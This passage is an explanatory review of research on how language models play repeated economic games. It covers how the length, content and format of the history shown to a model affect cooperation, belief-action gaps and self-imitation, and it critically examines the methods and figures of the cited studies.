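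With two actions, the best response to the belief earns more than the model's own play whenever the belief identifies the better action, unless the model already gives that action a probability of 100%. The higher payoff therefore doesn't show how often the model preferred the worse action. The prompt also said that players might adapt their strategies, which gave the model some reason to consider later rounds.

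Llama's treatment of the two letters is better evidence of a gap between belief and action. When the belief favoured A, Llama often chose A with a probability above 90%. When the belief favoured B, the probability of B was much lower and varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that the bias was towards the letter A itself, not the first option. Adding the decoded belief to the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably improve payoffs.

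The researchers also tried to change the belief directly by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the hidden state. In matrix games, this brought the models' choices closer to those they would make against the corresponding opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The effect may be weak because the models make little use of the belief, or because the probe's weights may not match the feature the models use.

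In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found a pattern in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B that affected cooperation. Varying the pattern's strength changed the probability of cooperating from 0% to 92.5%. When they repeated the extraction with new prompts, they got a different pattern, which had almost no effect.

Their study also shows that a history can have little influence on a move. A probe on any layer could detect whether the opponent had always cooperated or always defected, which was an easy test because the histories were never mixed. But when the researchers switched off the five components that attended most to the opponent's moves, the probability of cooperating changed by only about four percentage points. The names of the actions had a larger effect. When the actions were called Circle and Square,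 and the history contained the same move in every round, the model repeated that move with a probability of 85% to 93%. When they were called Cooperate and Defect, the model still cooperated with a probability of about 37% after constant defection.

The model seems to retain information about its opponent until it chooses a move. In Llama 3.1 70B, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30 and remained decodable up to the last layers. Predictions of the model's own move improved in layers 35 to 40. A model can therefore hold the right information about its opponent and still play inconsistently, for example by changing its move when the actions are renamed.

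A model can also play well when a probe recovers little about the opponent's type. In the version of the game where the type was hardest to decode, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%, more often than in versions where it was easier to decode. The models may have relied directly on the past moves and payoffs, without first working out the type.

### Reasoning and closed models

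Llama and Qwen3 had to answer immediately, but letting a model reason first can bring its action closer to its belief. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss 20B navigate a small grid. They used the model's inferred preferences to measure how much value each action lost compared with the best action under its decoded belief. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first.

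The decoded belief about the model's position became less precise over the same period, so the improvement didn't come from a more precise estimate. The model may have written some of the information into its reasoning, where a probe of the last few tokens would miss it.

For closed models, Sobotka and colleagues had to rely on stated beliefs. They tested GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. The two reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every task. They also showed little preference for any particular letter, while GPT-5.4 mini favoured B. The BCC fell over the rounds for all three models, but more slowly for the reasoning models.

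GPT-5.4 mini usually acted on its stated beliefs in simple games. Choosing the best response to those beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

Newer models have the same difficulty in a longer task. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage a simulated company's stock for 26 weeks. Each model correctly named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, such as a blocked port or a failing supplier, usually within a week. Yet the two models that named the problems slightly faster than the others had higher costs than a fixed ordering rule that ignored the warning signs.

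## What changes when more of the history is shown

Lengthening the history window gives the model more text to read and usually shows it different events. A player who sees only rounds 98 and 99 may see only friendly moves, while a player who sees all 99 rounds also sees a betrayal in round 40. If the second player defects, the cause could be the length of the record or its content, and the defection reflects a memory error only if the player misread the record.

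### A constant opponent

Playing against an opponent that always defects nearly isolates the effect of history length, because each new round repeats what the earlier ones showed. Once a player has recognised this opponent, cooperating can only lower its score. Fontana and colleagues used such an opponent in 100 games of 100 rounds to decide how much history to put in their prompts.

Against an opponent that never cooperated, Llama 2 with the full history settled on defection within about ten rounds. Its cooperation soon began to rise, though, and after round 50 it cooperated almost all the time. When it was shown only the ten most recent rounds, it kept defecting to the end. Fontana and colleagues tried several other window sizes, compared cooperation over the last ten rounds of each game, and chose a window of ten for the rest of their study.

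Llama 2's return to cooperation is an example of drift, a change over rounds, without a strategic reason, in how a player responds to the same recent situation. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the model preferred positive words such as "cooperate" and had trouble drawing conclusions from long prompts. A simple counting error is less likely, because the prompt included running totals, which Llama 2 could report almost perfectly. In round 60, the prompt would have listed 0 cooperations and 59 defections for the opponent.

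A ten-round window may have hidden the problem without fixing it. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the window contains ten identical entries, and from then on only the round numbers change. A model that defects when given this prompt in round 20 will probably defect in round 90 too. With the full history, the prompt grows every round, so the model's input is always new. Any cooperative move also stays in the history, where the model may copy it.

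The window size did not change how the other two models played. Llama 3 kept defecting, while GPT-3.5 moved towards defection more slowly and still cooperated in about 20% of rounds. So only one of the three models showed the drift, and that model dates from 2023.

### Copies of the same model

Liu and colleagues found that showing models more past rounds usually reduced cooperation. They tested seven open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, and had each play against copies of itself. They varied the history shown from 0 to 80 rounds and ran each combination of model, game and history length three times. They prompted the models to maximise their long-run payoff and to write out their reasoning before each move.

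Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other games:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pool. The harness multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a contributed point returns only half a point to the player who gave it. Everyone earns 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 point if nobody does.
- In the Trust Game, two players get 10 points each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection. Exploiting a cooperator can earn up to 20.
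- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2, which tempts each player to undercut the other slightly.

The table gives a sample of the cooperation rates, in percent.

| Game | Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
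| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS 20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS 120B | 42.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Public goods | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Public goods | Llama 3.3 70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 25.9 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Trust Game | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Trust Game | Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

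Models usually cooperated little when they saw no history, which makes sense because they couldn't reward or punish earlier moves. Cooperation often peaked with a short history window and then fell as the window grew. A model's cooperation could stay stable in one game and collapse in another, as it did for GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3.

### How many settings declined

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game when models saw more history, and call this the memory curse. They classed a combination as immune if cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every window, and counted the rest among the 18. Almost no combination reached 95% with no history, so the rule can only refer to longer windows. Even then, they didn't apply it strictly, since Qwen2.5-Coder counts as immune in the Trust Game despite falling to 90.2% with ten rounds visible.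 Mistral 7B is among the 18 in the same game, although its cooperation fell by only three points between windows of 2 and 80 rounds.

A direct comparison of those two windows still supports most of the finding. Cooperation was lower with 80 rounds visible in all 18 combinations, and in 15 of them it fell by more than 20 points. In the other three, which all involved Mistral 7B, it fell by 3 to 12 points. However, in 23 of the 28 combinations, the models cooperated more with 80 rounds visible than with no history at all, though sometimes only slightly.

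The size of the decline also depends on what counts as cooperation. In the Traveler's Dilemma, only a claim of 5 counts. Qwen2.5-Coder's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points a round. The players had mostly moved from claiming 5 to claiming 4, and they still earned well above the 2 points a round they would have earned if both had made the lowest claim.

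### Five hundred rounds at 99%

According to the paper, the games had a 99% chance of continuing after every round, so only about 0.7% of them should have reached the maximum of 500 rounds. But all the runs apparently lasted that long. Seven models, four games, nine windows and three runs of 500 rounds make exactly 378,000 rounds, the number of reasoning traces Liu and colleagues report.

The models couldn't know this, so in each round they had the incentives of a game that would probably continue. But late rounds count for more in the averages than they would in games that really ended at random. Rounds after the hundredth make up 80% of a 500-round game, but only about 37% of all rounds played in games with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. Late rounds also contain most of the difference between large windows. Windows of 40 and 80 rounds show the same record until round 41, because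 there are no older rounds to leave out.

Liu and colleagues also report payoffs that weight each round 1% less than the one before, which roughly corrects for this. In the Trust Game, Gemma 3 12B earned 8.59 points a round with a two-round window and 5.19 with an 80-round window. With the weighting, the figures are 8.79 and 6.32, so the loss is smaller but still substantial.

### An error or a consistent response

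A player can cooperate less with a longer window without misreading anything. Suppose a player defects whenever it can see at least one defection by its opponent, and the opponent defects by accident in 2% of rounds. The chance of seeing a defection in a window of k rounds is

1 − 0.98^k.

The player cooperates in 96% of rounds with a history window of 2 but in only 20% with a window of 80, even though it follows the same rule and reads every entry correctly in both cases.

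When two such players meet, each retaliation also goes into the record and provokes more. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of spiral. One stray defection leads to a defensive reply, and a long window keeps both in the prompt for many rounds.

Some of the reasoning that Liu and colleagues quote fits this account. With 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game, Gemma 3 wrote in round 256 that Player 1 "continues to consistently choose A1", the label for defection, and chose to defect too. When it could see only two rounds, it cooperated in round 3 to try to break a run of defections. But these are selected examples, and the researchers asked no comprehension questions. Some models may also have overcounted the defections or missed signs that the other player was willing to cooperate again.

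### Replacing the record

To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced all but the latest entries with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table gives cooperation rates in the Trust Game, in percent.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 60 invented, 20 real | 78 invented, 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
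| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 24.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 18.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 53.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 45.6 | 87.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 29.8 | 45.4 |

The two right-hand columns show that all five models cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones than with 2 real rounds alone. So an 80-round record does not always make these models defect, and a longer record can increase cooperation. The invented rounds showed both players cooperating, so the models may have copied their own listed moves rather than trusted their partner more.

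Liu and colleagues varied the content of the record but kept its length fixed, so their experiment doesn't show whether length also does some harm. Seventy-eight identical entries are easy to read, but a real record of 80 mixed rounds may not be. An experimenter could test this by lengthening the record from 10 to 80 rounds while keeping the share of defections at, say, one in ten.

The researchers did try a mixed record in the Traveler's Dilemma, where both players made the lowest claim in some invented rounds and the highest in others. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS 20B cooperated in 3.1% of rounds, compared with 41.8% when all the invented rounds were cooperative. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout stayed at or very close to 100% with either record, which the paper treats as resistance to the defections. But the mix was meant to match the proportions in the original play. If it was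 based on each model's own games, these two models saw hardly any defections, because they had almost always claimed 5, the highest amount.

A very short record can also reduce cooperation. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in a simulated two-dimensional space. Each copy played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and could move towards or away from them. The prompt always gave the neighbours' current moves, and could also include up to three past encounters with each neighbour. Average cooperation was 89.9% with no past encounters, 26.0% with one and 7.8% with three.

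Three short entries are hardly enough to overload a model, but they contained defections from the start because half of the players began by defecting. The prompts also gave each player a personality, such as a high score for neuroticism, and asked it to explain its choice in terms of that personality and its past encounters. When Hishiki and colleagues left the personalities out, cooperation was broadly maintained, so the effect of the record depended on what else was in the prompt.

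### Players with different windows

In most of these comparisons, changing how many rounds a player could see also changed how the game went. Liu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by pairing a player that saw 2 rounds with one that saw 80, so both went through the same events but could see different amounts of that history.

In the Trust Game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated in 32.3% of rounds with the short window and 4.2% with the long one. All five models in this test cooperated more with the short window, by between 10 and 28 percentage points. However, the short-window player was always Player 1, and according to the paper, payoffs in the Trust Game depend on the player's role, so role may account for part of the gap.

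The public goods game has no such roles, and its results were less uniform. When one short-window player joined two with long windows, GPT-OSS 20B cooperated in 37.7% of rounds with the short window and 5.0% with the long one. The gap was 22 points for Mistral 7B, 5 points for Gemma 3, and less than 1 point for the two Llama models.

Liu and colleagues conclude that even a single long-window player spreads distrust through a group. The GPT-OSS 20B results fit this conclusion, since replacing one short-window player with a long-window one reduced the group's cooperation from 47.4% to 28.2%. But Llama 4 Scout cooperated more in both kinds of mixed group (88.7% and 90.1%) than when all three players had short windows (82.6%).

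With three runs per condition, the results can also vary a lot by chance. For GPT-OSS 20B groups in which everyone saw 80 rounds, the cooperation rate was 5.2% in the main results but 21.2% in this comparison.

### The effect of written reasoning

Cooperation usually stayed higher when Liu and colleagues told the models to answer with only a move. With 80 rounds visible, it was higher without written reasoning than with it in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in 4, and equal at 100% in the other 7. Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the Trust Game without written reasoning, but in only 6.9% of rounds with it.

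Some of this stability seems to come from ignoring the history rather than from forgiveness. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every window, even with no history. In the public goods game, it never cooperated except at the three-round window, where its cooperation rate was 79.2%. Several other models also had odd results at three rounds that closely resemble their results with reasoning, so some runs may be in the wrong column.

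Rates still fell for models that did respond to the record. In the Trust Game, GPT-OSS 120B fell from 90.6% with two rounds visible to 1.6% with 80, although the prompt didn't ask for an explanation. Both GPT-OSS models are built to reason before they answer, so they may have reasoned anyway.

Liu and colleagues also examined the wording of the models' reasoning to look for the cause. In GPT-OSS 20B's texts, words such as "trust" and "mutual" were 57% less frequent with a history window of 80 rounds than with one of 2, and words such as "betray" and "risk" were slightly less frequent too. They therefore describe the change as a loss of cooperative intent rather than growing paranoia. But a model that has chosen to defect has less reason to write about mutual benefit, so the wording may be only a result of the choice, not its cause. A second word list, meant to detect backward-looking reasoning,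 includes "consistently" and "pattern", which a model could equally use to praise a loyal partner.

To test whether the style of reasoning affects the moves, researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, selected for their attention to the future rather than for the final move. With 80 rounds visible, the fine-tuned model cooperated in 95.9% to 100% of rounds in each of the four games. Before fine-tuning, it had cooperated in 16.6% of rounds in the Traveler's Dilemma and 34.8% in the Trust Game.

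The reasoning that passed the filter ended in cooperation 98% of the time, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Liu and colleagues point out that the effect carried over to games with other labels for the moves. This is true of the Traveler's Dilemma, where cooperation is A3, but in the other three games it is A0, as in the training texts, according to the prompts in the appendix. The success in the Traveler's Dilemma makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised a label, but it could still have learned a general preference for the cooperative option.

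Two further experiments would help decide between these explanations. One is to train a second copy of the model on cooperative reasoning that doesn't refer to the future. The other is to have the fine-tuned model play an opponent that always defects. If it kept cooperating for 100 rounds, the training would have made it insensitive to the record rather than better at using it.

### Cutting the history in the middle of a game

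A harness can also shorten the window partway through a game. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deleting the evidence of defection would restore cooperation in 20-round games against an opponent that always defected. The players were Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini. After 14 rounds, the harness removed the records of the opponent's defections, kept only the last three rounds, kept only the last seven, or left the history unchanged as a control.

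Half of the games had no history in the prompt from the beginning. The table gives the change in cooperation from the first 14 rounds to the last six, in percentage points.

| Change to the history | All games | Games with history | Games without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −5.36 | −10.02 | −0.69 |
| Defections removed | −5.06 | −4.17 | −5.95 |
| Last 3 rounds kept | −4.37 | −7.04 | −1.69 |
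| Last 7 rounds kept | −7.04 | −9.23 | −4.86 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence "deepens the collapse of cooperation", but their control group results contradict this. Cooperation fell about as much in the control group, where the history was left intact, as in the other groups. Among the games with history, it fell most in the control group. They also state that the deepest cut produced the sharpest drop, which is incorrect because keeping three rounds deletes more than keeping seven.

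The games without history give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. There was no history to delete in these games, so all four treatments were the same, yet their results differ by more than five points. The differences among the games with history are hardly larger.

Most of the decline also comes from the first round. Models with access to the history always cooperated in that round, when the record was still empty, and almost never in the next. The first round alone adds about seven points to an average over 14 rounds. Without it, cooperation in the games with history would have been about 10.4% before the deletion and 9.2% after it, so the deletion could have caused little of the decline.

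The paper's retaliation probabilities have a similar problem. Monoli and colleagues report a 92% chance of defecting after the opponent defects, and list separate figures for rounds that followed cooperation, but the opponent never cooperated. The figures must therefore refer to the model's own previous move, so they measure how often it repeated that move.

There was also little reason to expect cooperation to return. Keeping only the last three or seven rounds against this opponent leaves three or seven defections, which justify defecting as well as 14 do. Removing the defections is a better test, because it leaves no sign of the opponent's hostility. Even then, models with history didn't return to their first-round cooperation. The paper describes the history as only "briefly cleared", so new defections may soon have replaced the old ones. In half the games, the prompt also kept the model's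 earlier reflections on its strategy, including its reasons for defecting.

Monoli and colleagues blame these reflections for the failure to recover. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points in games with reflections and 2.7 points in games without them. But the drops were almost the same in the control group, where nothing was deleted, at 7.8 and 2.9 points. The comparison therefore can't show that reflections kept the models from recovering after a deletion.

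### Why Llama 2 went the other way

Llama 2 cooperated more when it could see the full history, while most of the models Liu and colleagues tested cooperated less when shown more past rounds. The main difference is what the extra rounds contained. Llama 2's opponent never changed, so the extra rounds added no new information about it. In Liu and colleagues' games, copies of the same model reacted to each other, and the extra rounds kept old defections and retaliations in view.

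The two changes also differ as strategy. Nothing Llama 2 did could get its opponent to cooperate, and each cooperative move lost it a point, so returning to cooperation was a mistake however it read the record. A copy that has recently defected, however, may well do so again, and defecting in return can be a sensible response to a record read correctly. It still leaves both players worse off than if one had resumed cooperating and the other had followed.

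The prompts also differed. Fontana and colleagues told Llama 2 the game would last 100 rounds and asked for its move first and its reason second, so it couldn't use the explanation to reach its decision. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, the models reasoned before choosing a move, so they could go over past defections first.

If content matters more than length, window size should make little difference when players rarely defect. This was true in the prisoner's dilemma between copies, where five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round at every window from 1 to 80. *CoopEval* (2026), which included newer models such as GPT-5.2, also found that window size had little effect on cooperation in repeated games. When players relied on information about one another's reputations instead, cooperation was higher with shorter windows.

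## How a model's own earlier moves and words steer later ones

Half of the moves in a game record are the model's own. Tit-for-tat uses only the other player's moves, but a language model reads both players' moves, and its training makes it likely to continue the pattern of its own. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing texts, which often contain repetition. After 40 rounds of "you Cooperate", "Cooperate" is a likely next word whatever the other player has just done.

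Self-imitation is a model's tendency to repeat its own earlier moves or mistakes instead of applying its rule afresh. It is one possible cause of drift, but it is hard to spot in a game because players often have good reasons to repeat themselves.

### Copying oneself and copying the opponent

The following invented game has reached round 8.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
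| Model | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | ? |
| Other player | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | ? |

So far, the model has played exactly like tit-for-tat, which would defect in round 8 because the other player defected in round 7. A model that repeats its own last move would cooperate, as would one that repeats its most common move, since it has cooperated in six of seven rounds. But generous tit-for-tat would sometimes cooperate too, so one cooperative move doesn't prove that the model is copying its own earlier moves.

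The next table gives each rule's probability of cooperating after each outcome, with the model's own move first.

| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeat own last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat own commonest move, if that is C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copying one's own last move and copying the opponent's last move lead to different moves only after rounds in which the players chose differently. When both players always cooperate, all three rules produce the same game.

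Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) ran 16-round prisoner's dilemma games in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round when playing another copy of the same model. We can't tell from these games whether a model was repeating its own earlier moves, copying its partner's or choosing to cooperate each time.

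Games against scripted opponents are more informative. Against an opponent that always defected, a model that cooperated first and then copied its own move would have earned 16 of a possible 32 points. Most models earned about 30, so their opening move did not determine the rest of their play. But once a model switched to defection, both players defected from then on, so copying its own moves again looked the same as copying its opponent's.

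Another scripted opponent alternated between defecting and cooperating. Always defecting against it would earn 64 points in these games, while tit-for-tat would earn 56 and cooperate in half the rounds. The models typically scored between the mid-50s and low 60s and cooperated in 30% to 50% of rounds. Georgousis and colleagues describe this as a short exploratory phase followed by steady defection, but five to eight cooperative moves out of 16 are a lot for a short phase. The figures would also fit models that often copied the opponent's last move, and a round-by-round record would show which explanation is right.

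### Comparing early and late rounds

To test for drift, a researcher can compare how often a model cooperates after the same previous outcome early and late in the game. For an outcome such as CD,

change after CD = P(cooperate after CD, late rounds) − P(cooperate after CD, early rounds).

Suppose that, over many 100-round games, a model cooperates after 6 of 30 CD outcomes in rounds 2 to 20, and after 21 of 30 in rounds 81 to 100. Its cooperation rate after CD has risen from 20% to 70%. If the moves were independent, the standard error of that 50-point increase would be about 11 points, but moves within one game usually aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

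A player with a fixed memory-one strategy would have the same chance of cooperating after each of the four outcomes throughout the game, so its observed rates would change only by chance. But a change can have causes other than drift. By round 80, the model may have learned that the other player always returns to cooperation after a single defection, which makes it sensible to keep cooperating after one. It may also follow a rule that depends on more than the last round, or be preparing for a known final round.

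Pooling different opponents can also produce a change. Early CD outcomes may come from games with many kinds of opponent, while late ones come mostly from games with opponents that still defect after 80 rounds. The average can then shift even if the model's response to each opponent stays the same.

Copying is easier to tell apart from learning when the model faces one scripted opponent, the game ends at a random point, and the prompt explains the opponent's program, so that the model has nothing to learn about it. The direction in which the model's play changes also helps to tell them apart. If the model is copying its most common move, its play should shift towards that move after every outcome, whereas learning should shift its play towards whatever works against that opponent.

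Llama 2's return to cooperation against an opponent that always defected counts as drift by this test, because learning could only have made it cooperate less. Copying its own most common move doesn't easily explain why Llama 2 began cooperating again, since it had just settled on defection. But copying could have sped up the change once the record contained more cooperative moves.

### Errors that lead to more errors

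A model can also carry forward a mistake. If it writes that it has 52 points when it has 55, and later adds each payoff to that figure, every total will be three points too low even if it makes no further mistakes. Self-imitation would also make new mistakes more likely.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task with no other player. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

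Most of the models were almost perfect in the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers tested looking up numbers and adding them as separate tasks, accuracy stayed near perfect. Most of the difficulty came from keeping the total up to date, which a player also has to do if the harness doesn't print the scores.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether past errors caused new ones by replacing the models' earlier answers in the chat history and controlling what share of the replacements were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were. The history was always the same length, so length alone can't explain the difference.

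Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones, but they did not handle errors better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose. Gemma 3 12B did better when shown only its most recent turns. This works here because each new total depends only on the previous one, but it would not work for a player that needs to count all past defections.

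The evidence that one error leads to another is weaker outside experiments that insert errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found errors in 8.9% of reasoning steps that followed an error, compared with 3.1% of steps that followed a correct one. Hard problems could produce the same pattern, because they make errors likely at every step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this objection to most such findings, but accepts that experiments with inserted errors support a causal claim.

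Errors don't always multiply. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. After recovering from one error, the agents also recovered from 56.8% of later ones. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. Some types may be easier to correct, but the result doesn't suggest that an error in the record usually stops a model from correcting later ones.

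### The pull of frequent moves

In the running-total task, every turn has one right answer. The multi-armed bandit, a problem modelled on a row of slot machines, is a closer parallel to choosing between cooperation and defection. Each action gives a random reward around its own average, and the player has to find the action with the highest average. There is no opponent, so the rewards never change in response to the player's choices.

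In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems with ten actions. They filled the history with random choices, repeated the last action up to 100 times, and asked the model to choose the next one. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The researchers call this frequency bias. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance.

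The larger model instead tended to choose the action with the highest average payoff so far, without trying enough of the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, this could lead to the opposite of self-imitation. Suppose a model has earned 3 points in each of ten rounds of mutual cooperation and 5 points from a single defection. Frequency bias would favour cooperation, but the higher average payoff would favour defection, even though the other player, unlike a slot machine, may retaliate.

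Further training reduced the bias. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train the smallest model on its own written reasoning. When the history contained at most ten repetitions, the share of choices going to the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%. That share remained high when the history contained many repetitions.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested eight very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on the two-player games Connect Four and Othello and on Sokoban, a one-player puzzle about pushing boxes. Gumaan added a failed move to the record as if the model had just tried it, along with a message that it had failed, and measured how likely the model was to repeat the move.

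A failed move was the model's top choice in 12% of cases before it appeared in the record and in 23% afterwards. Almost all of the increase came from recording the move, since a neutral "Move received" message had nearly the same effect as a message about the failure. The effect was clear in only four of the eight models, and Llama 3.2 1B showed the opposite.

The result also reversed for mistakes that the models were already likely to make. Recording such a move reduced the share of cases in which it was the top choice from 66% to 32%. Recording a move therefore made it more likely only when it had been unlikely to begin with. Both moves in a prisoner's dilemma are usually plausible, so these results don't imply that recording a move will always make a model more likely to repeat it.

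Gumaan also compared versions of OLMo 2 1B from different stages of training. The effect was present after the first stage, before the model had learned to act as an assistant. It mostly disappeared after preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. This supports the idea that copying comes from learning to continue text, though the comparison covers only one small model.

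### Repetition in very long runs

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes repetition over a much longer run, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue. Once its prompt grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal, and the passage gives no counts. Pokémon is a single-player game, so the run is not evidence of how a model responds to another player's strategy.

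A repeated game could reach that length after roughly 150 rounds if the harness kept 500-word replies in a full transcript.

The Pokémon agent may also have repeated itself because it had lost information. According to a description quoted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the harness replaced the stored actions with a summary every 100 turns and shortened the summaries every 1,000 turns. If a summary omitted a failed attempt, the agent could try the same thing again without copying anything.

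In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that the record of a model's latest action mostly kept it from repeating that action. They took 300 histories of Qwen3 8B solving tasks with software tools and deleted the latest action and its result from each. The model then repeated the action in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was intact.

Even with the full history, Qwen3 8B repeated an earlier action and got the same result in 29.0% of tasks. When the harness summarised older steps, a quarter of runs repeated an action that still appeared word for word in the prompt. These tasks were not games against another player, but they show that a model can repeat itself because the record is missing or because it uses a complete record poorly.

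A model's earlier words can steer it too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models relied too heavily on their own past replies in about 14% of turns in a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations. In a game, an early remark such as "I will never trust this player again" could have a similar effect if it stays in the prompt.

### Reasoning and newer models

Some of these effects shrink when a model reasons before answering. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy in turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They also suggest that the models worked out each turn more independently because the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns.

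Not all forms of reasoning help. Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt asked them to, still became less accurate when the history contained errors. Their earlier reasoning had to stay in the history because they stopped reasoning without it. A harness that keeps old explanations may therefore preserve the influence of past errors, which fresh reasoning could remove.

Newer models don't simply copy their recorded behavior. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks such as filling in a weekly plan. They stopped other models' runs at 319 points where the plan contained a wrong entry, edited the history, and let one of the two continue. They then took the next two or three entries that still needed correcting or filling in and measured how many were right at the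 end.

A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. But when the researchers rewrote the past action so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. A model that copied from its record should have done better with the correct value in it. The false record may have made the entry look finished, leading the model to leave the error in place. Most runs also reached the 24-step limit, which may account for part of the difference.

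The same problem would arise if a researcher tested self-imitation by changing a model's past defections to cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, the record would show the other player retaliating for no reason, and the model might respond to that instead of copying its own moves. A scripted opponent that ignores the model's moves avoids the problem, as long as the researcher corrects the payoffs to match the edited moves.

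## Whether the history comes as a transcript, a table or running totals

A model's old replies can influence its next move only if the harness sends them back, as it does in a full transcript. A table leaves them out and lists only the moves and payoffs of each round. The harness can also print running totals beside the table or in place of it. All of these formats can describe the same rounds, but a model may play differently depending on which one it gets.

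### Two traffic games

Goodyear and colleagues compared transcripts and tables directly. They took an earlier experiment in which 18 people repeatedly chose routes through a small road network, and replaced the people with 18 copies of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In each of 40 rounds, every copy received 400 points minus the cost of its journey.

The first game has two roads, upper and lower. If n drivers take the same road, each loses 10n + 210 points. With nine drivers on each road, everyone loses 300 points and keeps 100. This is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by switching alone. A driver who switched would be the tenth on the other road and would lose 310 points.

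The second game adds a bridge between the roads, which drivers can cross without losing points. On each road, a driver loses 10 points for every driver using one stretch, and a fixed 210 on the other. The bridge joins the two stretches where the loss depends on traffic, so a driver who crosses it avoids both fixed losses. With 18 drivers, a driver loses at most 180 points on either of these stretches, so taking the bridge saves at least 30 points whatever the others do.

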